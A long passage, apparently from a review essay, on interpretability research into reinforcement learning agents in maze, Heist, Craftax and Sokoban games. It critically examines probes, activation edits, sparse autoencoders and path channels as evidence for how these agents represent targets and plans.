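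$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so long routes don't automatically score lower than short ones. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. This difference compounds over a route. If every step of a ten-step route had the average probability, the chance of making no wrong move would rise from about 1.3% to about 2.6%.

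Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than either edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for tracking cheese that they hadn't found. The edits may also have been weaker because raising one number in a channel only crudely copies the effect of real cheese. Mini and colleagues tuned the size of both edits to redirect the agent, so the 40% and 11% from resampling are better evidence of how the network normally works.

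### The pull of the top-right corner

Neither real cheese nor an edited activation always wins against the corner. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a decision square and tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. They used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
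- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, used the three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it hadn't been fitted to. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed a little over a third of the errors, but much of the agent's choice between cheese and corner remains unexplained.

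The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still affected whether the agent went for it after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. If the cheese is 20 steps away in two mazes, but in one it lies just behind a wall, the agent is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall. They describe this as pursuit activated by visual closeness. They found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

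The agent seems to follow the same rule for cheese that exists only in its activations. It went to the cheese when the resampled channels placed it near the top-right corner, but ignored it when they placed it far away, as it often does with real cheese. The edits to channel 55 also worked less well for squares far from the path between the start and the corner. The cheese maps thus appear to supply a location to a later step that weighs going to the cheese against going to the corner.

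In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also found a bias towards the top-right corner in a maze network, along with features for walls and pathways. The maze agent is therefore a fairly clear case of a mixture, with a detector that works across the maze and a preference for a place where it was rewarded in training. We can't tell from this agent whether a network treats different targets alike, because it had only one target.

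### Heist and the agent that plays it

Heist, another Procgen game, has several targets. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes the goal as stealing a gem hidden behind a sequence of blue, green and red locks, each opened by a key of the same colour. The colours of the walls and background vary between levels. Some levels have all three keys and locks, while the simplest have none, so the agent only has to reach the gem.

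A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examines an agent trained on this game. The aim was to extend Mini and colleagues' work to an agent that has to choose between targets. Ben Sturgeon probably wrote the thesis, because his profile on Manifund, a research funding site, describes research on the internals of reinforcement learning models at the same university with the same supervisor.

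The network follows the design in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) and has 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels, because the small network didn't learn a successful policy from a limited supply. By the end, its average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

An agent that scores this well on unseen levels can't have memorised them. But every level with three keys requires them in the same order (blue, green, red), so, as on the three-key grid, high reward is no evidence against the agent having learned that order.

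The agent did learn something like a sequence. The thesis tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one entity (a blue key, green key, red key or gem) in each of the four arms. The shortest way to finish was to walk straight to the gem, but the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time.

### The same maze with four different entities

To see how the network distinguishes the entities, the thesis used a T-shaped maze with a single entity at the end of one arm. The agent walked through it once. At every step, the experimenter recorded four versions of the image, identical except that the entity was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. The experimenter then averaged each channel's activations over the whole image and tracked these averages over the walk.

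The thesis found that the same channels were active for all four entities, at different levels, in the third and fourth groups of convolutional layers (conv3a and conv4a). It didn't find separate channels for blue keys and red keys. The average correlation between the entities' activation curves was 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The thesis concludes that the network uses shared channels and distinguishes the entities by the strength of the activations.

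High correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Write the average activation of a channel at step $t$, with entity $e$ in the maze, as

$$m_e(t)=s(t)+d_e$$

Here $s(t)$ is the channel's response with nothing at the end of the arm, and $d_e$ is what the entity adds. Suppose $s(t)$ is 2.0, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.7 over four steps, a blue key adds 0.3 and a red key adds 0.9. The curves for the two keys then have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the channel represents. A channel that responded mainly to the walls and slightly to red pixels would produce the same result.

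The four images differ in only one small part of the maze, so nearly everything that affects the averages is the same, including the agent's own movement. An empty arm would have been a useful control. If its curve also correlated with the others at 0.95, the high correlations would come from the maze and not from any processing of entities. The thesis summary reports neither this control nor one with a useless object of the same colour and size as a key. Averaging over the image also discards location, so the comparison can't show that the network encodes the positions of the four entities in the same way.

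The first layer, by contrast, has five channels that each identify blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five that do so for red keys and three for the gem. The network therefore seems to start with fairly specialised detectors and combine their signals later. The later layers could use one shared code, or several separate codes that run through the same channels.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

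If the level of activation marks the entity, changing the level might change the target. In the cross maze, the thesis added the same constant to every activation in a layer, over a range of values. With +4.8 in conv4a, the agent took the green key first in 94% of trials, and with −5.8 it took the red key in 52%. At the extremes the agent more often collected nothing, but overall it still found its way through the maze.

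This is the strongest evidence that the Heist network has reusable parts. The constant is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about where the green key is, and the experimenter varied each entity's position within its arm. An agent that reaches the green key 94% of the time is therefore probably getting the key's location from the image. But if the green key was always in the same arm, the constant might instead have made the agent favour that arm. If the agent did use the image, the network has usable information about the green key's location even when the agent would normally head for the blue key, and the route-finding works for both keys.

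Offsets in other layers could also steer the agent. In conv2a, an offset of +0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials. In the first layer, an offset could send it to the gem in 50% of trials, compared with at most 12% for conv2a and 3% for conv4a. The experimenter had to find these constants by trial and error, and according to the summary, it is hard to predict which constant will select which entity.

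The result is much weaker evidence that the network marks its targets by a level of activation. A simple model with four separate detectors behaves in a similar way. Suppose the agent goes to whichever key produces the strongest signal, and an offset of $c$ affects the signals differently because later layers give them different weights:

$$S_{\text{blue}}=3+0.1c,\qquad S_{\text{green}}=2+0.5c,\qquad S_{\text{red}}=1-0.5c$$

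These numbers are invented for illustration. Without an offset, blue has 3, green 2 and red 1, so the agent goes to the blue key. At $c=4.8$, green has 4.4, blue about 3.5 and red −1.4, so it goes to the green key. At $c=-5.8$, red has 3.9, blue about 2.4 and green −0.9, so it goes to the red key. No signal in this model represents the current target or how far the episode has progressed.

The thesis has another explanation. Average activations rise as the agent collects entities, so a positive offset makes the network behave as it would later in an episode, when the green key is next. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. If three keys contributed equally, each would account for a rise of about 3.9. An offset of 4.8 is slightly more than the rise per key, which fits the switch from blue to green.

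By the same arithmetic, an offset of about +8 should select the red key, but the thesis found the highest rate of red-key collection at −5.8. The arithmetic is rough because it takes one channel as typical of all 32, and large offsets may break the agent's behaviour. Still, a single scale running from early to late doesn't predict that a negative offset leads to the last key. The summary suggests that the signal may wrap around, and calls the result uncertain. The model with separate detectors doesn't need that assumption, but nobody has tested it on this network.

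### Clamping parts of the maze

To explain why the averages rise, the thesis examines where in the maze the activations change. In channel 18, strongly negative values lie along the corridors the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an entity, the values around it jump to nearly zero. The thesis calls this spatial gating.

It then tested the pattern by clamping activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze and leaving the fourth alone. The image hadn't changed and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unclamped arm in 100% of trials. When the experimenter shuffled the entities, the agent avoided the clamped arms whichever entities they held. Removing channels from the intervention one at a time left 13 of the 32, which still kept the agent out every time. Dropping a single channel from these 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

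The thesis summary says that the negative values mark places worth visiting, but also that they suppress future targets until their turn comes. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the values suppressed targets, setting them to zero should release those targets and attract the agent. The agent stayed away, which supports the first description.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Clamping all the activations in an arm erases whatever they encoded there, including any sign of a key. If the agent's later layers receive information about only one entity, the agent will go to that entity, whether the network uses negative values as a gate or relies on ordinary detectors.

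Many convolutional networks replace negative values with zero before passing them on. If this network does so directly after conv4a, the next layer receives 0 whether the value was −12.6 or 0, and clamping can work only by removing positive values. Clamping only the negative values in one run and only the positive values in another would show which the agent relies on.

Either way, this is the firmest causal result in the thesis, because zero is within the activations' normal range. It shows that the agent chooses among places using information stored at the matching positions in the network. But the clamping works for any entity in the arm, so it provides almost no evidence about how the network distinguishes a blue key from a red one.

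Clamping only one arm would reveal more. If the experimenter clamped the arm with the blue key and the agent then took the green key from the three left, that would suggest that the agent ranks the colours. Another test would swap the activations at the blue and green keys' positions. If those activations encode each key's identity, the agent should go to the green key's position as though the blue key were there.

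The thesis does include an experiment on changing identity at a single position. The experiment clamped one channel at one location in a maze with all four entities at the ends of different arms, and recorded where the agent went. Different ranges of values in the same channel redirected the agent to different entities, as expected from the shared code. However, most of the successful values were far outside the normal range, and the summary acknowledges that the experiment reveals structure in the weights more than the network's normal operation.

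### What the probes read

The thesis also uses linear probes, trained on each layer, to predict which entity the agent should collect next and which direction it should move. In the table, "fc" means a fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

| What the probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
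| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The thesis interprets these figures as evidence of two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers compute how to reach it. The figures for the target fit the first stage reasonably well. The second stage depends on a small difference, since accuracy for direction is highest in fc2, at 67.3%, but is already 63.6% in conv3a and drops to 51.7% between them.

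The low scores at the two ends of the network look more like failed probes than missing information. Several single channels in conv1a identify an entity with over 90% accuracy, and a probe on the whole layer could give those channels large weights and ignore the rest. The whole-layer probe's score of 20.0% probably means the fitting went wrong, perhaps because the layer has so many activations. At the other end, the summary attributes the low scores to fc3 compressing everything into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. But a layer that contains the action probabilities should predict the agent's direction better than any other.

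The 99.3% for the current target is also less informative than it appears. Let $b$, $g$ and $r$ be 1 if the blue, green or red key is still in the maze and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe could give the four possible targets these scores:

$$\text{blue}=4b,\qquad \text{green}=2g,\qquad \text{red}=r,\qquad \text{gem}=0.5$$

With all three keys present, the scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probe correctly outputs "blue". After the agent takes the blue key, the scores are 0, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probe correctly outputs "green". The probe is right every time, though it uses only which colours are on the screen. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network represents one of the keys as its target.

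*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* included baseline probes, but the Heist summary gives no baseline for raw images or an untrained network. A linear probe on raw Heist images might do badly, since the walls and background change colour from level to level. In that case, training would have made the remaining keys much easier to decode, but this would not amount to encoding the current target.

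### What the sparse autoencoders could have split

The mixed channels might still have contained a separate code for each entity. To test this, the thesis trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels and five training runs per layer. Replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions left the agent at 102% of its original performance for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. Single features still redirected the agent to several entities, which the thesis takes as confirmation that the network shares channels among entities.

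The near-perfect reconstruction makes this less convincing. An autoencoder with enough features can copy a layer without analysing it, because any activation is the difference between two values that are never negative:

$$h=\max(0,h)-\max(0,-h)$$

Copying the 32 channels of conv4a in this way takes 64 features, and the autoencoder had 128. A copy would reconstruct the layer perfectly, but its features would mix entities just as the original channels do. The penalty on active features discourages copying, but how strongly depends on the size of the penalty. The summary doesn't report the average number of features active at each position, which would help show whether the autoencoder had found a sparser description or had mostly copied the channels.

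### Identity, colour and order

The thesis contrasts the shared channels in Heist with the dedicated cheese channels in the maze agent, and suggests that networks with one goal may represent it differently from networks with several. This contrast is uncertain because a channel for cheese and a channel for any target behave identically in a game with no other targets, so the channels Mini and colleagues found could be either. The two networks also differ in depth and training, and the researchers found the maze agent's channels by looking at maps but the Heist agent's by comparing averages.

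In Heist, the key that opens the first lock is always blue and is always the agent's first target. If a channel's activation differs between pursuing the blue key and pursuing the red one, the difference might reflect the key's colour, the stage of the game or the network's choice of target. The offset experiments don't separate these explanations, because all three factors change together in training.

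Colour is the simplest way to tell the keys apart. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find out why such agents seem to prefer colour to shape. They attribute the preference to how the agents learn to detect the goal object. If the Heist network also detects keys by colour, different colours could easily produce different activation levels even if the network doesn't use those differences for anything else.

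The T-shaped maze rules out one version of the stage explanation, that the activations track the number of entities remaining. Each image contained only one entity, so this number was the same for all four, yet the activation levels differed. The network could still have learned to associate red with the end of an episode.

The preference for blue also has more than one possible explanation. None of the layers described in the summary carries information over from earlier steps, so the agent can't remember collecting the blue key. The order it seems to have learned must be a rule about the current image, such as "go to blue if it's there, otherwise green, otherwise red, otherwise the gem". That rule is correct in every training level but pointless when there are no locks. It's a shortcut for choosing between targets, and it needs detectors that can find each one.

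The cross maze result is also evidence against the alternative explanation that the agent goes to whatever it can reach. That rule would earn full reward in training, where the locks usually leave only one useful entity within reach. But in the cross maze all four entities are within reach, so the rule does not explain why the agent chooses blue 93% of the time.

The agent's training may also favour the blue key. If levels with fewer keys leave out the later colours, blue is the most common key in training and red is the rarest. The agent may also have mastered the levels with only a blue key first, and Brown and Young found that goals an agent learns early can persist. The agent could then keep preferring blue without having learned a full sequence. The preference for blue is therefore good evidence of a heuristic, but we can't tell which one from the 93% alone.

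Both views of what such agents learn are partly right about this agent. It can find all four entities in new mazes, and the offsets show that its navigation isn't tied to the blue key, but its choice between the entities follows a habit from training. The evidence is weakest on whether the network uses one code for all the entities, which its representation would need to be fully general.

### Breaking the link between key and order

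The most informative change would be to train a new agent on levels where the colours come in random order. The agent wouldn't need a panel or an instruction, because it could see which lock blocks the way and fetch the matching key. An experimenter could then compare situations that never occur in the original game.

| Comparison in the new agent | If activation levels reflect the stage | If they reflect the colours on screen | If they reflect the selected target |
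|---|---|---|---|
| One key is left, and it is blue or red | same | different | different |
| The same keys are on screen, but the locks have changed places, so blue or red is next | same | same | different |
| Blue is next, with three keys left or with one | different | different | same |

The second comparison is the most useful. Swapping a blue lock and a red lock keeps the amount of each colour in the image the same and removes no keys, so a change in activation levels would be hard to explain unless the agent's target had changed. The experimenter would need many layouts to average out the effect of moving the locks.

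If the new agent had no favourite colour in the cross maze, the fixed order probably caused the preference for blue. The agent might still collect a key before going to the gem, because it can't learn from random orders that a key is useless without a lock. To learn that, it would also have to train on levels with keys but no locks, where walking straight to the gem earns the reward soonest.

A new agent might encode keys differently from the old one, so some tests have to use the original network. That network was trained on levels with different numbers of keys. If the key in one-key levels is always blue, the experimenter can compare it with a red key that is the last one left in a level with more keys. In both cases only one key remains, so a difference in activation can't come from the number of keys remaining, though it could still come from colour.

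The experimenter would have to run these tests on several networks, because most of the Heist results come from a single saved version of one network. The spatial pattern persisted in versions saved at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels drifted. If training with random orders changed the levels, the experimenter would also have to show that the change was larger than the ordinary difference between two networks trained on the original game.

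## Is the information about targets used? The Craftax and Sokoban agents

A probe could identify the Heist agent's next target almost perfectly, but it may only have been detecting which keys were left on the screen. Researchers have tested more directly whether two other agents use information about their targets. Steering the activations of an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game, towards a different goal had no effect. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers can often redirect the boxes by editing the agent's internal map of where they will go. The two games make different demands, but the researchers also looked for different things in the two networks.

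### Looking for goals in Craftax

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and it earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. In 2025, *Searching for Goals* examined a Craftax agent with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO for 1 billion steps. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and it processes a stretch of past observations as well as the current one. It receives a symbolic description of the scene instead of pixels.

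The author hoped to find activations that record the agent's current goal, replace that goal with another and see the agent's long-run behaviour change. Linear probes for a list of candidate goals were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation. The scene and the agent's inventory often make the best next action clear. For example, if the agent has a pickaxe but no coal, and there is coal next to it, a probe can predict the goal from the observation alone. Steering with the vectors the probes learned didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

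### Why the failed probes don't settle it

The author concludes that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, so the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a network can use a representation of its goal even when a probe for it does no better than its baseline. The comparison is informative only when the same observation can occur with different goals, for example when an agent has already searched the area to its left and should now go right. This agent receives past observations, so such cases could exist, and a fairer test would use only those cases.

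The network could also encode its goal in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose two activations, $u$ and $v$, are each either 1 or −1, and the agent hunts cows when they match and mines coal when they differ. No linear probe on $u$ and $v$ can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. A later layer can easily do so with two ordinary units:

$$\max(0,u+v)+\max(0,-u-v)$$

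This sum is 2 when the activations match and 0 when they differ. If the network also passed the observation along, a linear probe would score as well as the baseline and fail to detect the goal code.

Steering may also have failed because the direction that best predicts "mine coal" encodes how much coal the agent is carrying. Changing it would then contradict the inventory, which the network receives again at every step. The results therefore count against a simple, linear goal code of the kind tested, but they don't rule out other codes.

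### Redirecting the agent through its weights

Weight grafting worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, each with a different reward. One copy earned reward only for killing cows, and others for gathering coal, crafting torches or building bridges across water. Most of the new rewards were for tasks that the ordinary game also rewards the first time an agent completes them. Two were for actions that help the agent navigate and explore.

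The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed, copied the most-changed ones into the original agent and measured its return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes. Transferring 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough to match the return of the fully retrained copy.

The small number is partly a product of the method. The extra training included a heavy penalty on the absolute size of the changes, which tends to concentrate them in few weights. Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 1, and training needs to raise its output by 1. Changing only the first weight takes a change of 0.5, while changing only the second takes a change of 1, so the penalty is smallest when only the first changes. A penalty on the squares of the changes would spread them over both weights, as 0.4 and 0.2. The small number therefore doesn't show that the original agent kept its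 goals in a few weights.

*Searching for Goals* interprets the grafts as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals. The original agent may already have a rule such as "if a cow is close, attack it", and the new weights make the agent follow it more often. In terms of the context-triggered rules discussed earlier, the graft raises the weight $g_i(s)$ on cows. The author found no sign of long-term planning or of a common set of goal weights that could be directed at any target, but calls the results inconclusive on whether the grafted weights evaluate actions against goals.

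Rewarding the agent for something that was never useful in the ordinary game could test this interpretation. If that took far more weights, the successful grafts had probably relied on existing reflexes. Either way, an agent that hunts cows has to find them, so the network probably detects cows. The study didn't test what form that information takes or whether the network encodes coal in the same way.

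### Two questions about every square

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The boxes are identical, and any box can go on any target.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that later studies examined. It is convolutional, like the Maze and Heist networks, but also carries activations over from one step of the game to the next. The version in most of these studies has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick.

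After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of new levels, whose layouts were too varied to memorise. It also solved more levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait before its first move. They took this as a sign of planning, but they studied only the network's behaviour, not its internals.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did examine them. They trained probes to answer two questions about each square of the board:

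- **Agent approach direction:** will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction will it next arrive?
- **Box push direction:** will a box be pushed off this square again, and if so, in which direction will the next one go?

The possible answers to both questions are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later in the episode, so the researchers can label a square only after it ends.

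Each probe received only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, and the probes far outperformed baselines that received the raw observation of the same square. Expanding the input to a 3 by 3 patch helped the baselines considerably but barely helped the probes on the network, so the network seems to store each answer at the square it concerns. An empty floor square looks the same whether or not a box will cross it in 20 moves, so the network must have brought in information from elsewhere on the board. But a baseline that sees at most nine squares is fairly easy to beat, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the network has a plan.

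### How the plan improves

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. In their examples, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often with several growing at once. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded paths predicted its later actions steadily better.

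Another experiment used levels with a target at the mouth of a corridor, a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target first blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor had length 2, two when it had length 10, and three when it had length 14. We would expect this if the agent's planned path spreads back from the far end at a limited speed, and the agent blocks the corridor when it moves before the path reaches the mouth.

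*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so the circles seem mainly to give its plan time to improve.

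### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these paths, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar size from randomly initialised probes.

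| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, probably because disturbing the squares on the short route can be enough to drive the agent off it. Their success rate varied widely between the five random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The result for boxes in layer 1 is therefore modest, but the result for boxes in layer 3 is hard to explain unless the vectors have the meaning that the probes assigned to them. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

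In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult levels that were not designed for it. They edited only the square where the agent, box or target currently was, and they also tested probes for which box and which target would come next. In the table, the F1 score measures the probe's accuracy, and 100 is perfect. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. The best case counts a success if any of the alternatives worked, because the agent may refuse a push that would ruin the level.

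| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent's own route was easy to change in the first study but hard here. One reason may be that Bush and colleagues edited a whole route and repeated the edit at every step, whereas the 2024 edits left the neighbouring squares inconsistent with the new direction. According to later work on the same network, the planned route also matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

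The last two rows are the most relevant to how the network represents entities. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, yet editing with it changed almost nothing. The network contains information about which box comes next, but there is little evidence that it uses this information in the form the probe detects.

### One box and two routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plan can be seen without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network and found 20 that each represent a box moving in one direction. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Another 10 channels do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels "path channels".

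To test how important the path channels were, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases.

To see how these channels produce a route, suppose an open room has a box at row 2, column 2, or (2,2), and its only target at (4,4), with rows numbered from the top. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The steps below are a simplified version of what the researchers found in a level with two equally good routes of this kind.

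1. **Both ends start a path.** Weights that respond to the image activate "down" and "right" at the box's square, (2,2). They also activate "right" at (4,3) and "down" at (3,4), because either push would put a box on the target.
2. **The paths grow.** Other weights extend each path by one square in a straight line. From the box, "down" spreads to (3,2) and "right" to (2,3). Working back from the target, "right" spreads to (4,2) and "down" to (2,4). Both routes are now complete, and a weaker set of weights links the directions at each turn.
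3. **The paths stop.** Negative contributions at targets and obstacles prevent a path from running past the target or through a wall.
4. **One direction wins.** The box can't go both down and right from (2,2), so the two channels suppress each other at that square until only one remains active.

The last step can be written as a toy calculation. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations for "down" and "right" at the box's square, and let each update strengthen a direction and subtract its rival:

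$$d_{\text{new}}=2d-r,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=2r-d$$

If $d$ starts at 0.52 and $r$ at 0.48, the next values are 0.56 and 0.44, then 0.68 and 0.32, then 1.04 and −0.04, so a lead of 0.04 becomes a clear decision after three updates. These numbers are invented, but the network's weights have this pattern. "Down" also reinforces itself slightly more than "right", which breaks ties. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

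The agent must also stand at (1,2) to push the box down from (2,2), and one of the "agent down" channels contains a copy of a "box down" channel, shifted up by one square. After the push, the new image shows the box at (3,2), and the network deletes the completed step.

The same weights can also weaken a path that runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back along the path, so another route can replace it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive in one large level, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

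These weights apply at every position, so they aren't a set of memorised levels. They also encode where a push will move a box, which is part of the transition model that Richens and colleagues' theorem requires of a general agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

The plan does involve a heuristic. Nothing in the path channels seems to measure the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects first. When the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing, it chose the longer one.

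### A code for squares or for boxes

An agent could represent a plan for several boxes in two ways. A code for individual entities would record that box A is at (2,2) and should go down, and that box B is at (5,3) and should go left. A code for places would record "down" at (2,2) and "left" at (5,3), whichever box is there. Both codes can produce the same behaviour, but only the first records which box is which.

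The evidence from Sokoban supports the view that the agent encodes places rather than individual boxes. The box probe and the path channels both concern the next box to leave a square, which can be any of the four. One can trace a particular box's route by starting at the box and following the encoded directions, but the researchers identified no channel for "box A" or "box B". The eight channels they classify as entity channels mainly mark targets, and some also mark boxes or the agent.

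This raises a problem when two routes cross. Suppose one box will go right through a square in 3 moves, and another will go down through the same square in 20. A single "next direction" can't represent both plans. The network has separate channels for the near and the more distant future, covering roughly the next 10 moves and the 10 to 50 after that. "Right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. Directions suppress each other only in the short-term channels, so "right" doesn't suppress "down". Once the first box has passed, "right" switches off and "down" moves into a short-term channel.

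The network thus distinguishes the boxes by where and when they move. This could become ambiguous if both crossings were more than 10 moves away, because two long-term channels would be active at the same square and the published labels don't indicate which move comes first. The network may record the order in some other way.

Some of the agent's behaviour seems to require treating boxes and targets as units. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent at first planned to push two boxes to the same target, although one of them couldn't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, it planned to push the other box to a different target. A code for places could produce this change if completing a route to a target weakened other routes to it, but nobody has shown that the network works this way. The agent also sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to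 the first. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how or when it switches.

In Sokoban, the network has little need to track individual boxes, because swapping two of them doesn't change the solution. On the three-key grid, by contrast, swapping the blue and green keys changes which square the agent should visit first. The Sokoban results therefore show that reinforcement learning can produce a spatial code that the agent uses, but not that it can bind a role to a particular entity. Similarly, clamping activations kept the Heist agent out of an arm of the maze whichever entity the arm held.

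A direct test would compare two histories that end with the same picture, but in one of them two boxes have swapped places. A code based only on places and the current board would be the same after both. The network has a memory, so it could in principle carry the difference forward. If its activations differed between the two histories, and swapping those activations changed which box the agent moved next, that would be evidence that it tracks individual boxes.

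### More boxes and larger boards

A code for places doesn't need more activations when boxes are added. Bush and colleagues gave their agent levels with five and six boxes, and in the examples they show, it still formed paths connecting boxes to targets. It also did this in levels where its own character was missing. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the agent found another route, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. The examples were handpicked, so they show what the network can do but not how often it succeeds.

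In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured success on a separate collection of levels. The network's final layers accept only a 10 by 10 grid, including the outer walls, so the researchers replaced those layers with a small set of probes that work on boards of any size.

| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
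| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The low overall rates are hard to interpret, because the agent failed more than half the levels even at familiar sizes. The replacement probes also matched the original network's choice of action only 77.9% of the time on ordinary levels, so they may have caused some of the failures.

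A simpler test used a long zig-zag path. The agent solved it on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, however long it waited. The 2025 study of larger levels found that activations fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the path by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25. The rule for extending a path therefore still applied on larger boards, but training on small boards had made the signal only as strong as those boards required. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic.

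The path channels meet much of the definition of a general entity representation. They keep their meaning across layouts, the agent uses them to act, and they extend to additional boxes. But the additional boxes were a kind of object the network had trained on, and nobody has tested whether it would plan for a new kind that moves differently.

### Why the two agents may differ

One possible explanation is that the games make different demands. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes apparent. The agent sees the whole board, which gives it the information it needs to plan, but it isn't shown the routes. A network that works out the routes and stores them will earn more reward. In Craftax, the current scene and inventory often make the next useful action clear, so an agent can earn a lot of reward by reacting to them without storing a goal.

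This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the networks differ too. The Sokoban network has a grid of activations that matches the board and runs for several ticks before each move, and both features make it easier to store and refine a map of routes. They may not both be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network that has a spatial layout but lacks this kind of memory. Training a transformer on Sokoban and a DRC on Craftax would help separate the effect of the game from that of the network.

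The results may also depend on what the probes predict. The Craftax probes predicted the agent's goal, while the successful Sokoban probes predicted what would happen at each square. When researchers probed the Sokoban network for its next box or target, which is closer to what the Craftax probes predicted, their edits mostly failed there as well. From that result alone, they might have concluded that the Sokoban agent had no usable plan. The equivalent experiment in Craftax would use probes to predict, for each square in view, whether the agent will go there and what it will do there.

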